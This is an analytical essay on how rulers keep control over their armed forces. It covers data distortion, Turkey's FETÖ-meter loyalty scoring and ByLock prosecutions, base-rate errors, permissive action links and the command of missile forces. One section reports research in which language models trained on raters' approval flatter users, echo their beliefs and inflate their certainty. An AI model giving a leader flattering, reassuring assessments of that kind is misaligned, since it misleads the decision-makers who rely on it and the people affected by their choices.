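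Sensors would have helped less with Saddam's other mistakes. He knew that American troops were gathering in Kuwait because, as his deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz put it, "it was all over the television screen", but he didn't believe they would invade. A camera also couldn't have shown whether Iraqi soldiers would fight. General Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander who understood the American plan better than most, admitted that he had wrongly expected his own men to fight long and hard.

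Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a more general reason for doubt. Machine learning makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as what kind of vehicle appears in a blurred image. But predictions are useful only with good data and with judgement about what to predict and how to act on the results. Companies rely on institutions for both, including shared technical standards, quality checks and ways of settling disputes. War undermines these conditions because it is rare and chaotic, the enemy tries to deceive, and people on the same side disagree about aims.

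Lindsay expects military automation to work best in bureaucratic tasks such as logistics, administration and personnel. Where officers are afraid, these may be among the worst tasks to automate, because they depend on records that the officers falsify. AI models have become far more capable since Lindsay wrote in 2023, and a current one might detect that a battalion's fuel use doesn't fit the exercises it reported, but only if nobody had adjusted the fuel records to match.

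In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make a dictator's decisions worse. Farrell explains that officials manipulate any data that affects their careers, and a system trained on it will reproduce the distortions. It may then reinforce them, because dictatorships allow little of the open criticism that could correct them. Farrell concedes that the article's claims were more plausible than proven, but points to later research by Eddie Yang that tested a similar idea.

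Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. After years of censorship, people had learned not to write what they thought, so the posts were a poor basis for teaching the model to recognize what they might say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts barely improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

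Yang studied civilians, so the result may not apply to soldiers' readiness reports. But it suggests that a ruler gains more from a source his subordinates can't influence than from more reports from them. For an army, that source could be an ally's satellites or a foreign news broadcast. Such sources are most useful for finding the enemy, and a ruler still depends heavily on the people in his own brigades to learn what condition the brigades are in.

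### Systems tuned to please the leader

A leader can also get bad advice from a system with good data if its builders have trained it to agree with him. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Position* (2026) explains that when raters reward affirmation, models become more likely to echo a user's beliefs and endorse questionable ideas. In a dictatorship, the leader's rating may matter most. Engineers who have seen a gloomy forecast anger him have good reason to adjust the software before the next briefing, even if nobody tells them to. They might raise the number of broken tanks it takes to mark a battalion as unready, and the leader would see only the reassuring result.

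Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automated systems can make bad data look authoritative, and that private vendors may hide how uncertain their products are. A dictator who has learned to doubt his generals' promises might therefore believe the same promises when a computer generates them.

It is less clear how much flattery changes decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants did tasks such as dividing an investment portfolio and forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, received advice from a language model and then made a final decision. The advice disproportionately favored their first inclination, but this did not necessarily distort their decisions.

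Flattery may have more effect on confidence. In *Sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus reports that a Princeton study found a flattering AI can make people more certain than they should be. The two findings are compatible, because flattery might leave a leader's choice unchanged but make the leader less willing to reconsider it. Leaders can also replace advisers and software they dislike, which participants in an experiment usually can't.

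Researchers studying military uses have raised a related concern about trusting language models too much. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites researchers who warn that the models may escalate conflicts disproportionately, and others who see value in them for military decision support only as aids to a human operator. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard in a dictatorship, where the operator may be afraid to contradict the leader or a computer that agrees with the leader.

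By 2 April 2003, Saddam had decided that the American columns approaching from the south were a deception and that the real attack would come from Jordan, to the west. At a meeting in Baghdad that day, Hamdani said that his troops were already fighting those columns. The defence minister replied that Saddam's assessment was a message from the president and not open to discussion. The Republican Guard's chief of staff said that Hamdani was mistaken, and nobody else supported him. A live map would have shown that Hamdani was right, but someone would still have had to take it to Saddam.

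## Digital surveillance of officers

A ruler who can't trust what officers report can still find out whom they call, where they go and what they do with their money. Rulers used to depend on informers for this. Informers can overhear a conversation at dinner, but the regime has to recruit and pay them, and one may invent a plot to ruin a rival. This is one reason regimes such as Saddam Hussein's kept several agencies to check one another. Phone companies and banks, by contrast, already hold records on almost every officer, going back to years when nobody suspected anything.

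| Record | Who holds it | What investigators look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and message logs | Phone companies | Contact with a known suspect | The two are relatives or colleagues |
| Phone location | Phone companies | Officers repeatedly in the same place | They work or live nearby |
| Payments | Banks and financial regulators | Money for a banned group | The group was legal at the time |
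| Career files | Personnel departments | Suspects who promoted one another | The officers were good at their jobs |
| Posts, subscriptions and websites visited | Internet companies, publishers and police | Sympathy with the ruler's opponents | Curiosity |

Turkish investigators have used all of these since 2016, some of them mainly against civilians.

Software matches records from different sources to the same officer, for example by phone number, and then scores that officer's loyalty. Officials can set how many points each sign of disloyalty is worth, or a machine-learning model can learn the values from the records of officers already known to be loyal or disloyal. Someone also has to decide what score justifies an investigation or a dismissal.

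### Turkey's FETÖ-meter

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to seize power and failed. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric then living in the United States, whose movement it calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organization (FETÖ). The movement denies involvement.

Officials argued that they needed unusual methods because Gülen had told his followers to hide their ties to him. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, in *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), reports that almost all the officers involved in the coup attempt denied taking part. It also accuses the movement of cheating in exams and jailing rival officers on false charges so that its own members could rise. The Turkish Embassy in Prague's *Turkish intelligence unveils secret codes used before coup attempt* describes a government minister's friend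 who showed none of the usual signs of membership, such as an account at Bank Asya, which had ties to the movement, or children in the movement's schools. But according to an intelligence document, he had contacted the head of the movement's military network in his province 109 times in a year through ByLock, an encrypted messaging app.

Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed a scoring system to find such hidden members. Turkut and Yıldız (2021), in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, describe this "FETÖ-meter" as an algorithm that ran in Excel. A navy office opened in September 2016 to operate it. Yaycı said that data were easy to get because the office only had to write to the institution that held them. Sixteen ministries and 25 other public bodies supplied records, including 19 million lines of banking data. The office also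 processed call and internet records for about a million phone numbers. It profiled at least 810,000 people, including serving and retired officers and their relatives.

A score card that a pro-government journalist published in 2018 has 58 main criteria and more than 200 subordinate ones. They include:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organization that the government closed by decree | 3.0 |
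| Taking part in the coup attempt, or suspicion of doing so | 1.8–3.0 |
| Having a relative whom the government dismissed by decree | 0.05–2.5 |
| Large swings in foreign-language exam grades | 0.8–1.5 |
| High marks from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| A NATO post or other military post abroad | 0.1–0.3 |
| Marrying within six months, with little or no engagement | 0.05 |

Officers with less than 1 point faced monitoring, and those with 1 to 2 points faced a thorough investigation. Two points were enough for suspension or dismissal, and 3 points made dismissal mandatory.

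Some of these criteria make sense as leads. If a movement leaks exam answers, its candidates may do very well in one exam and badly in the next. Investigators also looked for officers who had given the same number of correct answers. But the system also penalized successful careers. An officer with the maximum points for high marks from superiors (0.6), early promotion (0.3), work as a senior commander's aide (0.4), a post abroad (0.3) and staff-officer training (0.7) would have 2.3 points, enough for dismissal without any known link to the movement.

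Suspicion could also spread through a family without any new evidence. When the government dismissed an officer by decree, his relatives in the armed forces received points for being related to him. If it then dismissed one of them, other relatives' scores could rise too.

Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former naval officers who had fled to Europe, whom they found through personal contacts. All ten denied any link to the movement, and all had strong reason to deny it. But some of their accounts are specific. One officer said the navy's case against him included his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States, his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam and his work as a military attaché. Another said the navy asked the intelligence service whether he and 2,000 other officers had used ByLock, and began proceedings against them before it got an answer. He lost his post,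 and the intelligence service later reported no trace of the app on his phone. Defense Mirror's *Software To Aid Purge In Turkish Armed Forces* (2017), which summarizes a Turkish newspaper report, says foreign missions and suspiciously rapid promotions also counted against officers.

Officials may have used the scores partly to justify choices they had already made. One interviewee who had worked in Yaycı's office said that its lists gave officers' ranks from before 2016 and included people who had died. Yaycı chose some of the office's staff from officers who had been prosecuted in the trials that the government now blames on the movement. These officers may have known whom to look for, but they also had grudges. Güven, writing for the news site Turkish Minute, quotes a critic who says that officials removed one colonel from the list of suspects after the software flagged him. The critic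 also says that ultranationalist officers and those who favoured closer ties with Russia and China did not face the same consequences as others.

It is unclear how many people lost their posts because of the system. Daily Sabah reported in 2018 that the system had identified 4,500 suspects in the navy. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals up to late 2020 to it, but a press release from their publisher, Statewatch (2021), gives at least 13,000. The higher figure is hard to accept because Turkut and Yıldız also say that the army used a separate system called SORI. The defence minister said in November 2022 that the armed forces had expelled 24,706 people since the coup attempt. According to Daily Sabah (2022), his ministry had approved 10,022 of these dismissals after internal investigations, and the rest followed law enforcement investigations. *Turkey's post-coup crackdown,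 10 years on*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government, puts the total at 26,206, including 150 of the 326 generals and admirals.

### ByLock as evidence

The encrypted messaging app ByLock operated from March 2014 to February 2016. Turkish intelligence obtained data from its servers in Lithuania, and in December 2018 the interior minister announced that investigators had identified 92,702 users, according to Daily Sabah's *Probe into FETÖ's encrypted app nets more than 92,000 suspects* (2018). Turkey's highest criminal appeals court had ruled in 2017 that joining the ByLock network proved a link to the Gülen movement, whatever the messages contained, because the app existed only for the movement's members.

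Turkut and Yıldız (2024), in *ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey*, dispute this. ByLock was available in the main app stores, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Google's store alone. A Turkish appeal court answered that downloading the app was not enough to exchange messages. A user also needed the other person's ID number and approval, which the court said suited a secret organization, according to the text of a later European judgment on lagen.nu. The court added that nearly all the messages officials had transcribed concerned the movement. These arguments make ByLock use a reasonable lead, but they don't prove that every user belonged to the movement, let alone plotted a coup.

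Some people on the lists had not knowingly used ByLock. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office said another app had redirected 11,480 phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. The German broadcaster DW reported that the prosecutor would seek the release of nearly 1,000 people unless other evidence linked them to the movement. According to Daily Sabah's *FETÖ installed ByLock on 11,480 smartphones without user permission* (2017), prosecutors said the movement had planted the redirection to hide its real users. If that is true, the movement had found a way to make loyal people look guilty under surveillance, and plotters could do the same to any officer whose phone they could reach.

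The data showed other signs of being unreliable. One of the exiled naval officers said the records showed him using the app for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness called impossible. The Dutch forensic company Fox-IT examined the intelligence service's technical report on ByLock and found inconsistencies that suggested someone had manipulated results or screenshots. Police have also relied on less direct evidence of contact. Daily Sabah's *Probe reveals FETÖ's surveillance of army* (2019) reports that investigators searched for calls between pay phones and officers because they believed the movement's handlers gave instructions this way.

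The European Court of Human Rights ruled on ByLock in 2023, in the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher whom a Turkish court had sentenced to more than six years in prison. The European court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) explains that Turkish judges had created an "almost automatic presumption of guilt" and denied Yalçınkaya access to the raw data about him. The government argued that the state of emergency after the coup attempt justified its measures. The court accepted that the situation was urgent and severe, but the ban on punishment without law applies even in an emergency. Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister called it unacceptable for the court to re-examine evidence that Turkish judges had found sufficient.

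In May 2026 the court extended this reasoning to other records, ruling that Turkish judges could not infer criminal intent simply from bank deposits, phone contacts and jobs that had been lawful at the time (Yeşil, *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, 2026). Seven judges dissented on this point, sharing the minister's objection that the court was reassessing evidence. Turkish courts have since been slow to correct their mistakes. By October 2026 they had reopened 1,499 cases after European rulings, but only 24 had ended in final acquittals and the rest were still pending, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026).

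### The base-rate problem

Even a test that is usually right will flag mostly innocent people if very few officers are plotting. Suppose there are 50 plotters among 10,000 officers, and the test catches 90 percent of plotters but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will catch 45 plotters, miss five, and flag about 498 innocent officers, so only one flagged officer in 12 is a plotter.

The result depends heavily on how many disloyal officers there are to begin with:

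| Disloyal officers among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged officers who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 150 | 135 | 493 | 22% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |

In the first row, the test flags 543 officers, so a ruler who took the results at face value would think he had nearly eleven times as many plotters as he really did. The second row matches the Turkish coup attempt, in which about 1.5 percent of military personnel took part, according to official figures. The third row might describe an army with a large hidden movement, in a country whose ruler treats membership itself as disloyalty. A ruler who believes in such a movement will trust the test more, and its mistakes may seem to prove him right.

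A second test can remove most of the errors if it is independent of the first. If it were equally accurate, applying it to the 543 flagged officers would leave about 41 plotters and 25 innocent officers. But an interrogator who knows the software has flagged someone is not independent, and neither is a second program that uses the same phone records.

Nobody knows how accurate these systems are. To find out, officials would need a group of officers whose loyalty they had established in some other way. The FETÖ-meter focused mainly on officers who had openly joined the coup attempt, but future plotters may have little in common with them.

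### Why a ruler might accept the errors

A ruler who dismissed all 543 flagged officers would lose about 11 innocent officers for each plotter he removed. He would still benefit if leaving a plotter in place would harm him more than 11 times as much as losing a loyal officer. A ruler who expects a coup to end in his death may well think the harm is that great. He can also give the vacant posts to his supporters.

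A 5 percent error rate does little to weaken deterrence either. In the earlier example of a plotter's calculation, punishing one loyal officer in twenty by mistake raises the detection rate needed for deterrence only from 33 to about 37 percent. But if the ruler repeated the test every year and its errors were random, it would wrongly flag about 23 percent of loyal officers at least once within five years.

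A surveillance system's mistakes may not be random. If it treats foreign languages, posts abroad and high marks from superiors as signs of risk, it will tend to remove the officers who are hardest to replace. A ruler may accept this if he considers able officers the most dangerous.

Innocent officers can protect themselves in several ways, most of them bad for the army. They can turn down courses abroad, avoid colleagues who might be under suspicion, or stop calling anyone outside their own unit. Resigning was risky in Turkey because the FETÖ-meter gave 0.2 to 0.4 points to officers who had asked to resign or retire between July 2016 and March 2017.

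Frightened officers may also accuse one another. The dismissals caused unrest in the Turkish navy, and Yaycı held long briefings to explain the criteria. A former officer who attended two of them recalled that Yaycı spent almost half of the later one urging people to confess in return for leniency. Daily Sabah reported that some officers the system had identified helped uncover more infiltrators. But the offer of leniency also gives innocent officers a reason to confess and name others, and those names then give the software new data.

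### Purges and the risk of a coup

Officers who expect the ruler to dismiss or imprison them whatever they do may decide that a coup is less dangerous than waiting, so the timing of a purge matters. Purges, like counterbalancing, are more likely when a ruler believes the risk of a coup is high, according to research that Sudduth reviews. But a ruler in danger also has the most to fear from officers who fight back. Purging is easier after a failed coup, which identifies some of his enemies and leaves them disarmed or in prison. Turkey's government began its mass dismissals after a failed coup.

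The evidence that purges provoke coups is limited. Sudduth cites a 2011 study of sub-Saharan Africa by Roessler, which found that coup attempts became less likely when rulers purged rivals and members of the rivals' ethnic groups from the regime, possibly because the remaining critics were too weak to succeed. But Acemoglu and colleagues argue that soldiers may overthrow a ruler before he can cut their resources. Both can be true if coups are most likely after officers learn of a planned purge but before the ruler carries it out. Roessler's result may also make purges look safer than they are, since rulers who expect strong resistance may not attempt one.

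Digital records could shorten the dangerous period, because the ruler can draw up a list of officers to purge without questioning anyone in the army. But if the plan leaks, officers can work out from the criteria whether they are likely to be on the list. Yaycı said he had begun work on his system seven or eight years before the 2016 coup attempt. Fear of a purge could therefore have been one of the plotters' motives, although this doesn't prove that they knew about his work.

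### AI and loyalty screening in 2025 and 2026

The FETÖ-meter worked more like a long questionnaire with a fixed number of points for each answer, though Michael Kirby, a former Australian judge who wrote the foreword to Turkut and Yıldız's first report, describes it as artificial intelligence. It is hard to find clear public evidence that any armed force used machine learning to rate its own soldiers' loyalty in 2025 or 2026. This proves little, because a security service would have good reason to keep such a system secret.

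The closest American examples involve people other than officers or traits other than loyalty. Sternstein, writing for Army Times, covers a plan to use AI to check whether professors with Pentagon funding have ties to China. Experts warned that unless humans made the final judgement, the software could misinterpret research partnerships and miss real espionage. Sternstein also covers scientists' concerns about devices that could use AI to monitor a soldier's mental state or even inner dialogue. Those concerns are about what the technology may become able to do and are not evidence that any army uses it to test loyalty.

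Current language models could already read officers' messages in bulk, which the FETÖ-meter could not do. Turkish intelligence had recovered millions of ByLock messages, ranging from greetings to instructions on how to avoid detection. A model that could tell these apart might clear many innocent users, if the authorities took the content of the messages into account. It might also misclassify a joke about the president as a threat. Officers who know that software reads their messages will write what the ruler wants to see, as Chinese social media users learned to do under censorship.

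## Permissive action links and software locks

A ruler who can't tell which officers are loyal can make their weapons useless without permission. The best-developed lock of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), which keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until a higher authority releases a code. The details are secret, but the general design is public.

### How a PAL works

A nuclear weapon can't go off unless electrical power reaches its firing system. A permissive action link (PAL) puts a coded switch in the circuits that arm the weapon, and the switch stays open until someone enters the right code. The crew still have to launch or drop the weapon, and separate sensors check that it has gone through the acceleration or free fall of a real flight before it can detonate.

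The first American locks were mechanical combination locks. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed, and the most advanced type uses a 12-digit code. A four-digit code alone gives little protection, because someone entering one every ten seconds could try all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours.

Later PALs lock up after a limited number of wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it. But a nervous crew or a saboteur can also disable the weapon by entering too many wrong codes.

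Someone who steals a weapon can also try to bypass its lock. Early PALs sat where a skilled person might have bypassed them, so designers moved the switch deep inside the weapon, where reaching it meant taking the weapon apart. They later added a protective skin that, if broken, disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory. Even so, Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes PALs as delaying unauthorized use rather than ruling it out.

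The code that unlocks a weapon is separate from the order to fire it. The card an American president carries proves the president's identity but does not contain the permissive action link (PAL) codes. Commanders well below the president hold those codes. Later PALs accept several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the rest locked. A training code lets crews practise without unlocking anything.

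### American weapons on allied soil

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) mainly because it worried about other countries' officers. In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe. They found armed aircraft on the runway with allied pilots in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

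The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, but President Kennedy overruled them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, orders devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. Kennedy chose among options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner's memorandum accompanies the order in the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme priority over other work.

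Installing PALs still took more than a decade. During a clash between two NATO members in 1974, apparently Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many weapons in the region had no PAL. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that about half the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s. The armed forces eventually saw an advantage in PALs, which let them spread weapons out in a crisis without giving up control.

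### Always and never

Feaver, whose theory of working and shirking appeared earlier, calls the underlying difficulty the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. To survive an attack, a country should scatter its weapons and let commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, but to prevent misuse, it should keep the weapons together and hold back the codes.

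Suppose an enemy attack has a 30 percent chance of cutting off any headquarters that holds the codes, and each headquarters has a 1 percent chance of misusing them during a crisis. If these events are independent, the choices look like this:

| Who can release the codes | Weapons can't fire when ordered | Someone misuses the codes |
|---|---|---|
| One headquarters | 30% | 1% |
| Either of two | 9% | 2% |
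| Any of three | 2.7% | 3% |
| Two, acting together | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two headquarters to agree almost eliminates misuse, but it gives an enemy an even chance of preventing the whole force from firing. Better communications would reduce this tradeoff. If an attack had only a 10 percent chance of cutting off a headquarters, relying on a single headquarters would leave the weapons unusable 10 percent of the time, with no increase in misuse. The estimated risk of misuse with two headquarters is also too low if the same conspiracy could reach both.

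Assertive control puts preventing unauthorized use first, so weapons stay locked if contact with the leader is lost. Delegative control lets the people holding the weapons fire them without further contact, because it puts the ability to fire first. British missile submarine crews, for example, have everything they need to launch.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, civilian control, and show how it conflicts with the other two. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach the president. Such pre-delegation fails if a PAL blocks the commander, so the commander needs the codes as well as the authority. But a commander with both can also make an unauthorized order look genuine to subordinates.

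Few nuclear states keep control of their weapons fully centralized or fully delegated at all times. Narang argues that all of them eventually give their militaries the ability to fire, and differ mainly in when. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a war with India, while China seems to wait until very late. A lock may therefore protect a ruler well in peacetime but much less in a crisis, when the ruler may also be more afraid of a coup.

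### The French test of April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France was preparing a nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara, and had recently postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready. President de Gaulle's government then ordered the test for 24 April or soon after. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us".

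Thiry hesitated, and nobody was sure which side the troops at the base would take. Staff sent a heavily guarded but empty convoy to the test tower while an engineer drove the device's core there in his small Citroën. Thiry carried out the test at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April despite blowing sand, about four hours after the coup had collapsed. It yielded roughly one kilotonne, far less than planned.

Tertrais, who reconstructed these events in the volume he edited with Sokolski, concludes that the rebels never came close to taking the device and that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show he was in charge. Gregory Giles, another contributor, puts more weight on luck. The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because detonating it required equipment in the test tower, so in that respect it was already locked. But staff at the base feared that the generals would use it as a bargaining chip,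 which they could have done with a locked bomb too. A lock also could not have determined which of two generals Thiry would obey.

### The Soviet consoles of August 1991

The Soviet president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each had a portable console, called a Cheget, for approving a nuclear launch. If the president's console fell silent during an alert, the power to authorize a launch passed to the other two, so an enemy could not block a launch by killing the president alone.

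The plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret service that controlled President Gorbachev's guards and telephones. On 18 August the KGB cut off his holiday home in Crimea, and he did not regain control of his console for about 73 hours. Nikolai Sokov, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, argues that Gorbachev's silence gave the other consoles their full powers. This helped the coup, although the rule behind it was meant to keep the weapons usable after an enemy attack.

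The plotters raised the alert level the next morning. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk recalled that staff loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft and gave the crews envelopes containing arming codes. Sokov thinks the plotters could have ordered a launch if the warning system had registered an attack, but can't say whether they could have done so without such a warning. Tertrais reports that the chiefs of the three strategic services had agreed to cut the plotters out of the system. The navigator's story suggests that at least the alert order still reached his base.

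The Russian government later took the president's guards and communications away from the KGB, but as far as is known it did not change the launch system. A PAL only checks whether the code is correct, so it would work for a usurper who had the code just as it would for a lawful president.

Locks were more useful when the Soviet Union broke up. In 1992 officers at bomber and missile bases in Ukraine and staff at two weapons stores swore allegiance to the new Ukrainian state. Ukraine then had physical control of some weapons but not the codes to arm them. Russian experts thought Ukraine could take operational control within nine months, so the codes gave diplomats time to negotiate. Feaver, comparing these crises, sums up the pessimists' view as "wetware trumps software, which trumps hardware", meaning that people matter more than procedures, and procedures more than devices.

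### Locks on conventional weapons

The same idea is harder to apply to tanks and drones, because an army has thousands of them and uses them constantly. Locks also may not stop a coup, since a coup may need very little shooting. Plotters can block a road or surround a television station with tanks that can't fire, as long as nobody else knows the tanks are locked.

A software lock could control more than firing. It could prevent a vehicle from starting without a cryptographic order, which is a message carrying a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It could also disable weapons within, say, 50 kilometres of the presidential palace. But if a foreign army reached the capital, the ruler would have to lift that limit quickly, and his officers might not be able to reach him in time. Saddam Hussein was often hard to reach even in peacetime.

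Remote disabling brings back the always/never problem. If a tank stops working when it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio. If it keeps working, a plotter can remove the antenna so that headquarters can't disable it.

A software lock can check a digital signature without AI, but AI makes the lock harder to bypass because it makes weapons depend on software. A crew might aim a locked tank gun by hand, but they can't easily fly a drone whose navigation and targeting software won't start.

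Some of these functions are already in use. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked Starlink satellite internet terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. This cut off Russian units that had relied on Starlink, but also some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their terminals in time. Suppliers can also weaken unlocked weapons by withholding information. When the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, weapons that relied on American targeting data became less useful.

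In March 2025, as Europeans worried that Washington might remotely disable their American-made F-35 fighters, the Pentagon's F-35 office said that the rumoured "kill switch" did not exist. There is no public evidence of one. Foreign air forces do depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and data about enemy radars. Without this support, they could still fly the F-35 at first but would become less effective over time.

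A similar argument arose over AI in 2026, when the US government claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter its model Claude during a war. The company said in a March court filing that it could not do so once the military was running the model. A ruler who distrusts his officers might also distrust such a denial from a foreign AI supplier.

### Refusing to fire

All these locks work by preventing action, so they can't make an unwilling crew fire. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, refused to launch a nuclear torpedo at American forces, and a code from Moscow would not have forced him to. A ruler facing a coup has the same problem if gunners on the loyal side won't shoot at fellow soldiers. One answer is to give the most important weapons to specially chosen units, as some rulers do with their missile forces.

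A valid order to an autonomous weapon might both unlock it and set it to work, with no crew to refuse. Whoever held the key would then need far fewer people to agree, whether they were the ruler or someone who had just overthrown the ruler.

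## Missile and nuclear forces under loyalist control

A ruler who trusts only a small circle can put it in charge of long-range missiles more easily than of tanks or infantry, because a missile force needs fewer people. For example, a force with 40 mobile launchers, three crews of five for each launcher, and 2,000 guards, drivers and technicians would need 2,600 men. By Quinlivan's ratio of soldiers to population, a community of about 18,000 could supply them.

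Missiles are also of little use for seizing a capital. A launch crew can't arrest ministers or hold a television station. A disloyal commander could fire at the palace, or use a warhead as a bargaining chip, but he would need other troops to take over the government.

Central control also hurts battlefield performance less in missile forces than in tank units, whose targets move, because many missile targets are ports, air bases and cities that a headquarters can choose months ahead. The ruler has good reason to keep control of these weapons, since they may be his only way to hurt an enemy that his army can't stop. But central control becomes a problem when an attack cuts the crews off from him.

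| Force | Who commands | Who guards the warheads | If the leader is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's missile force, 1991 | Saddam Hussein | Unclear; Iraq dispersed them before the war | Officers could fire chemical and biological weapons on conditions set in advance |
| China's Rocket Force | Xi Jinping, through the Central Military Commission | Traditionally a separate warhead base | No published rule |
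| North Korea's Strategic Force | Kim Jong Un | Probably units separate from the missile crews | A strike follows a plan decided in advance; Kim may also delegate |
| Iran's Revolutionary Guard missile force, 2026 | The Guards, who answer to the supreme leader | The Guards; the warheads are conventional | Units follow general instructions, and named successors replace dead commanders |

### Saddam's instructions in 1991

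Before and during the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam gave his missile force separate instructions for conventional warheads and for chemical and biological weapons. The force's commander, Hazim al-Ayyubi, later published a memoir in which Saddam personally orders him to fire conventional warheads at Israel. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* describes a meeting in January 1991 at which Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use.

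In 1995 Iraq told UN weapons inspectors that officers had advance authority to launch these weapons if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. Charles Duelfer, the inspectors' deputy head, later told the US Senate that Iraqi officials had described a looser condition to him, an American advance on the city. The looser condition makes a mistaken launch more likely, because an officer without communications might easily believe a false report that enemy tanks were near the capital, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else.

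The US secretary of state warned Saddam's foreign minister that America could eliminate the regime if Iraq used such weapons. David Palkki, a researcher quoted in Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, says that Iraq dispersed its forces and practised evacuating Baghdad. He acknowledges that there is "no smoking gun", but thinks Saddam clearly feared nuclear retaliation.

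Neither condition was ever met. The officers apparently did not misuse their authority during six weeks of bombing, but the war did not test whether they would have fired if they had lost contact with Baghdad.

It is doubtful that these preparations kept the Americans out of Baghdad, although Duelfer says the Iraqis believed they did. Washington seems to have expected chemical attacks anyway. The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* cites a CIA judgement that Iraqi forces were "virtually certain" to use chemical weapons if an offensive pushed them back. The coalition still attacked. American units also received reports on 20 and 27 January that Saddam had already ordered chemical attacks, which never came. After these false alarms, a real instruction that Iraq kept secret could add little to deterrence.

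### China's replaced commanders

China long relied on keeping nuclear warheads away from the people who fire missiles. In 2010 Mark Stokes, a researcher at the Project 2049 Institute, described a central storage complex in the Qinling mountains, where a separate organization looked after most of the warheads and supplied them to missile brigades. A brigade commander who turned against the leadership would therefore have had missiles but few or no warheads.

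In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy and the new commissar from the air force, so neither had built a following among missile officers. Wang lasted about two years before the Communist Party expelled him. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts all four past commanders of the Rocket Force among those officially purged and finds that the force suffered more than any other service.

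Lin and colleagues think a major reason for the purge was an investigation into corrupt procurement going back to the force's creation in 2015. They add that the force drew extra scrutiny because it controls the country's most important weapons. The removals don't show that Xi feared a nuclear mutiny, but concerns about bad equipment and doubtful loyalty are hard to separate, because an officer who sells contracts has shown that he will deceive the leader.

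Storing warheads apart from missiles may protect Xi less in future. The US Defense Department has reported that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Missiles that must launch within minutes need their warheads already fitted, so the loyalty of their crews matters more.

Narang expects China to loosen control only very late. China has not said who could order a launch if Xi were dead or out of contact. By February 2026 the wider purge had left only one general on the Central Military Commission, so few senior officers remained who clearly had the authority to pass on an order.

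### North Korea's order in advance

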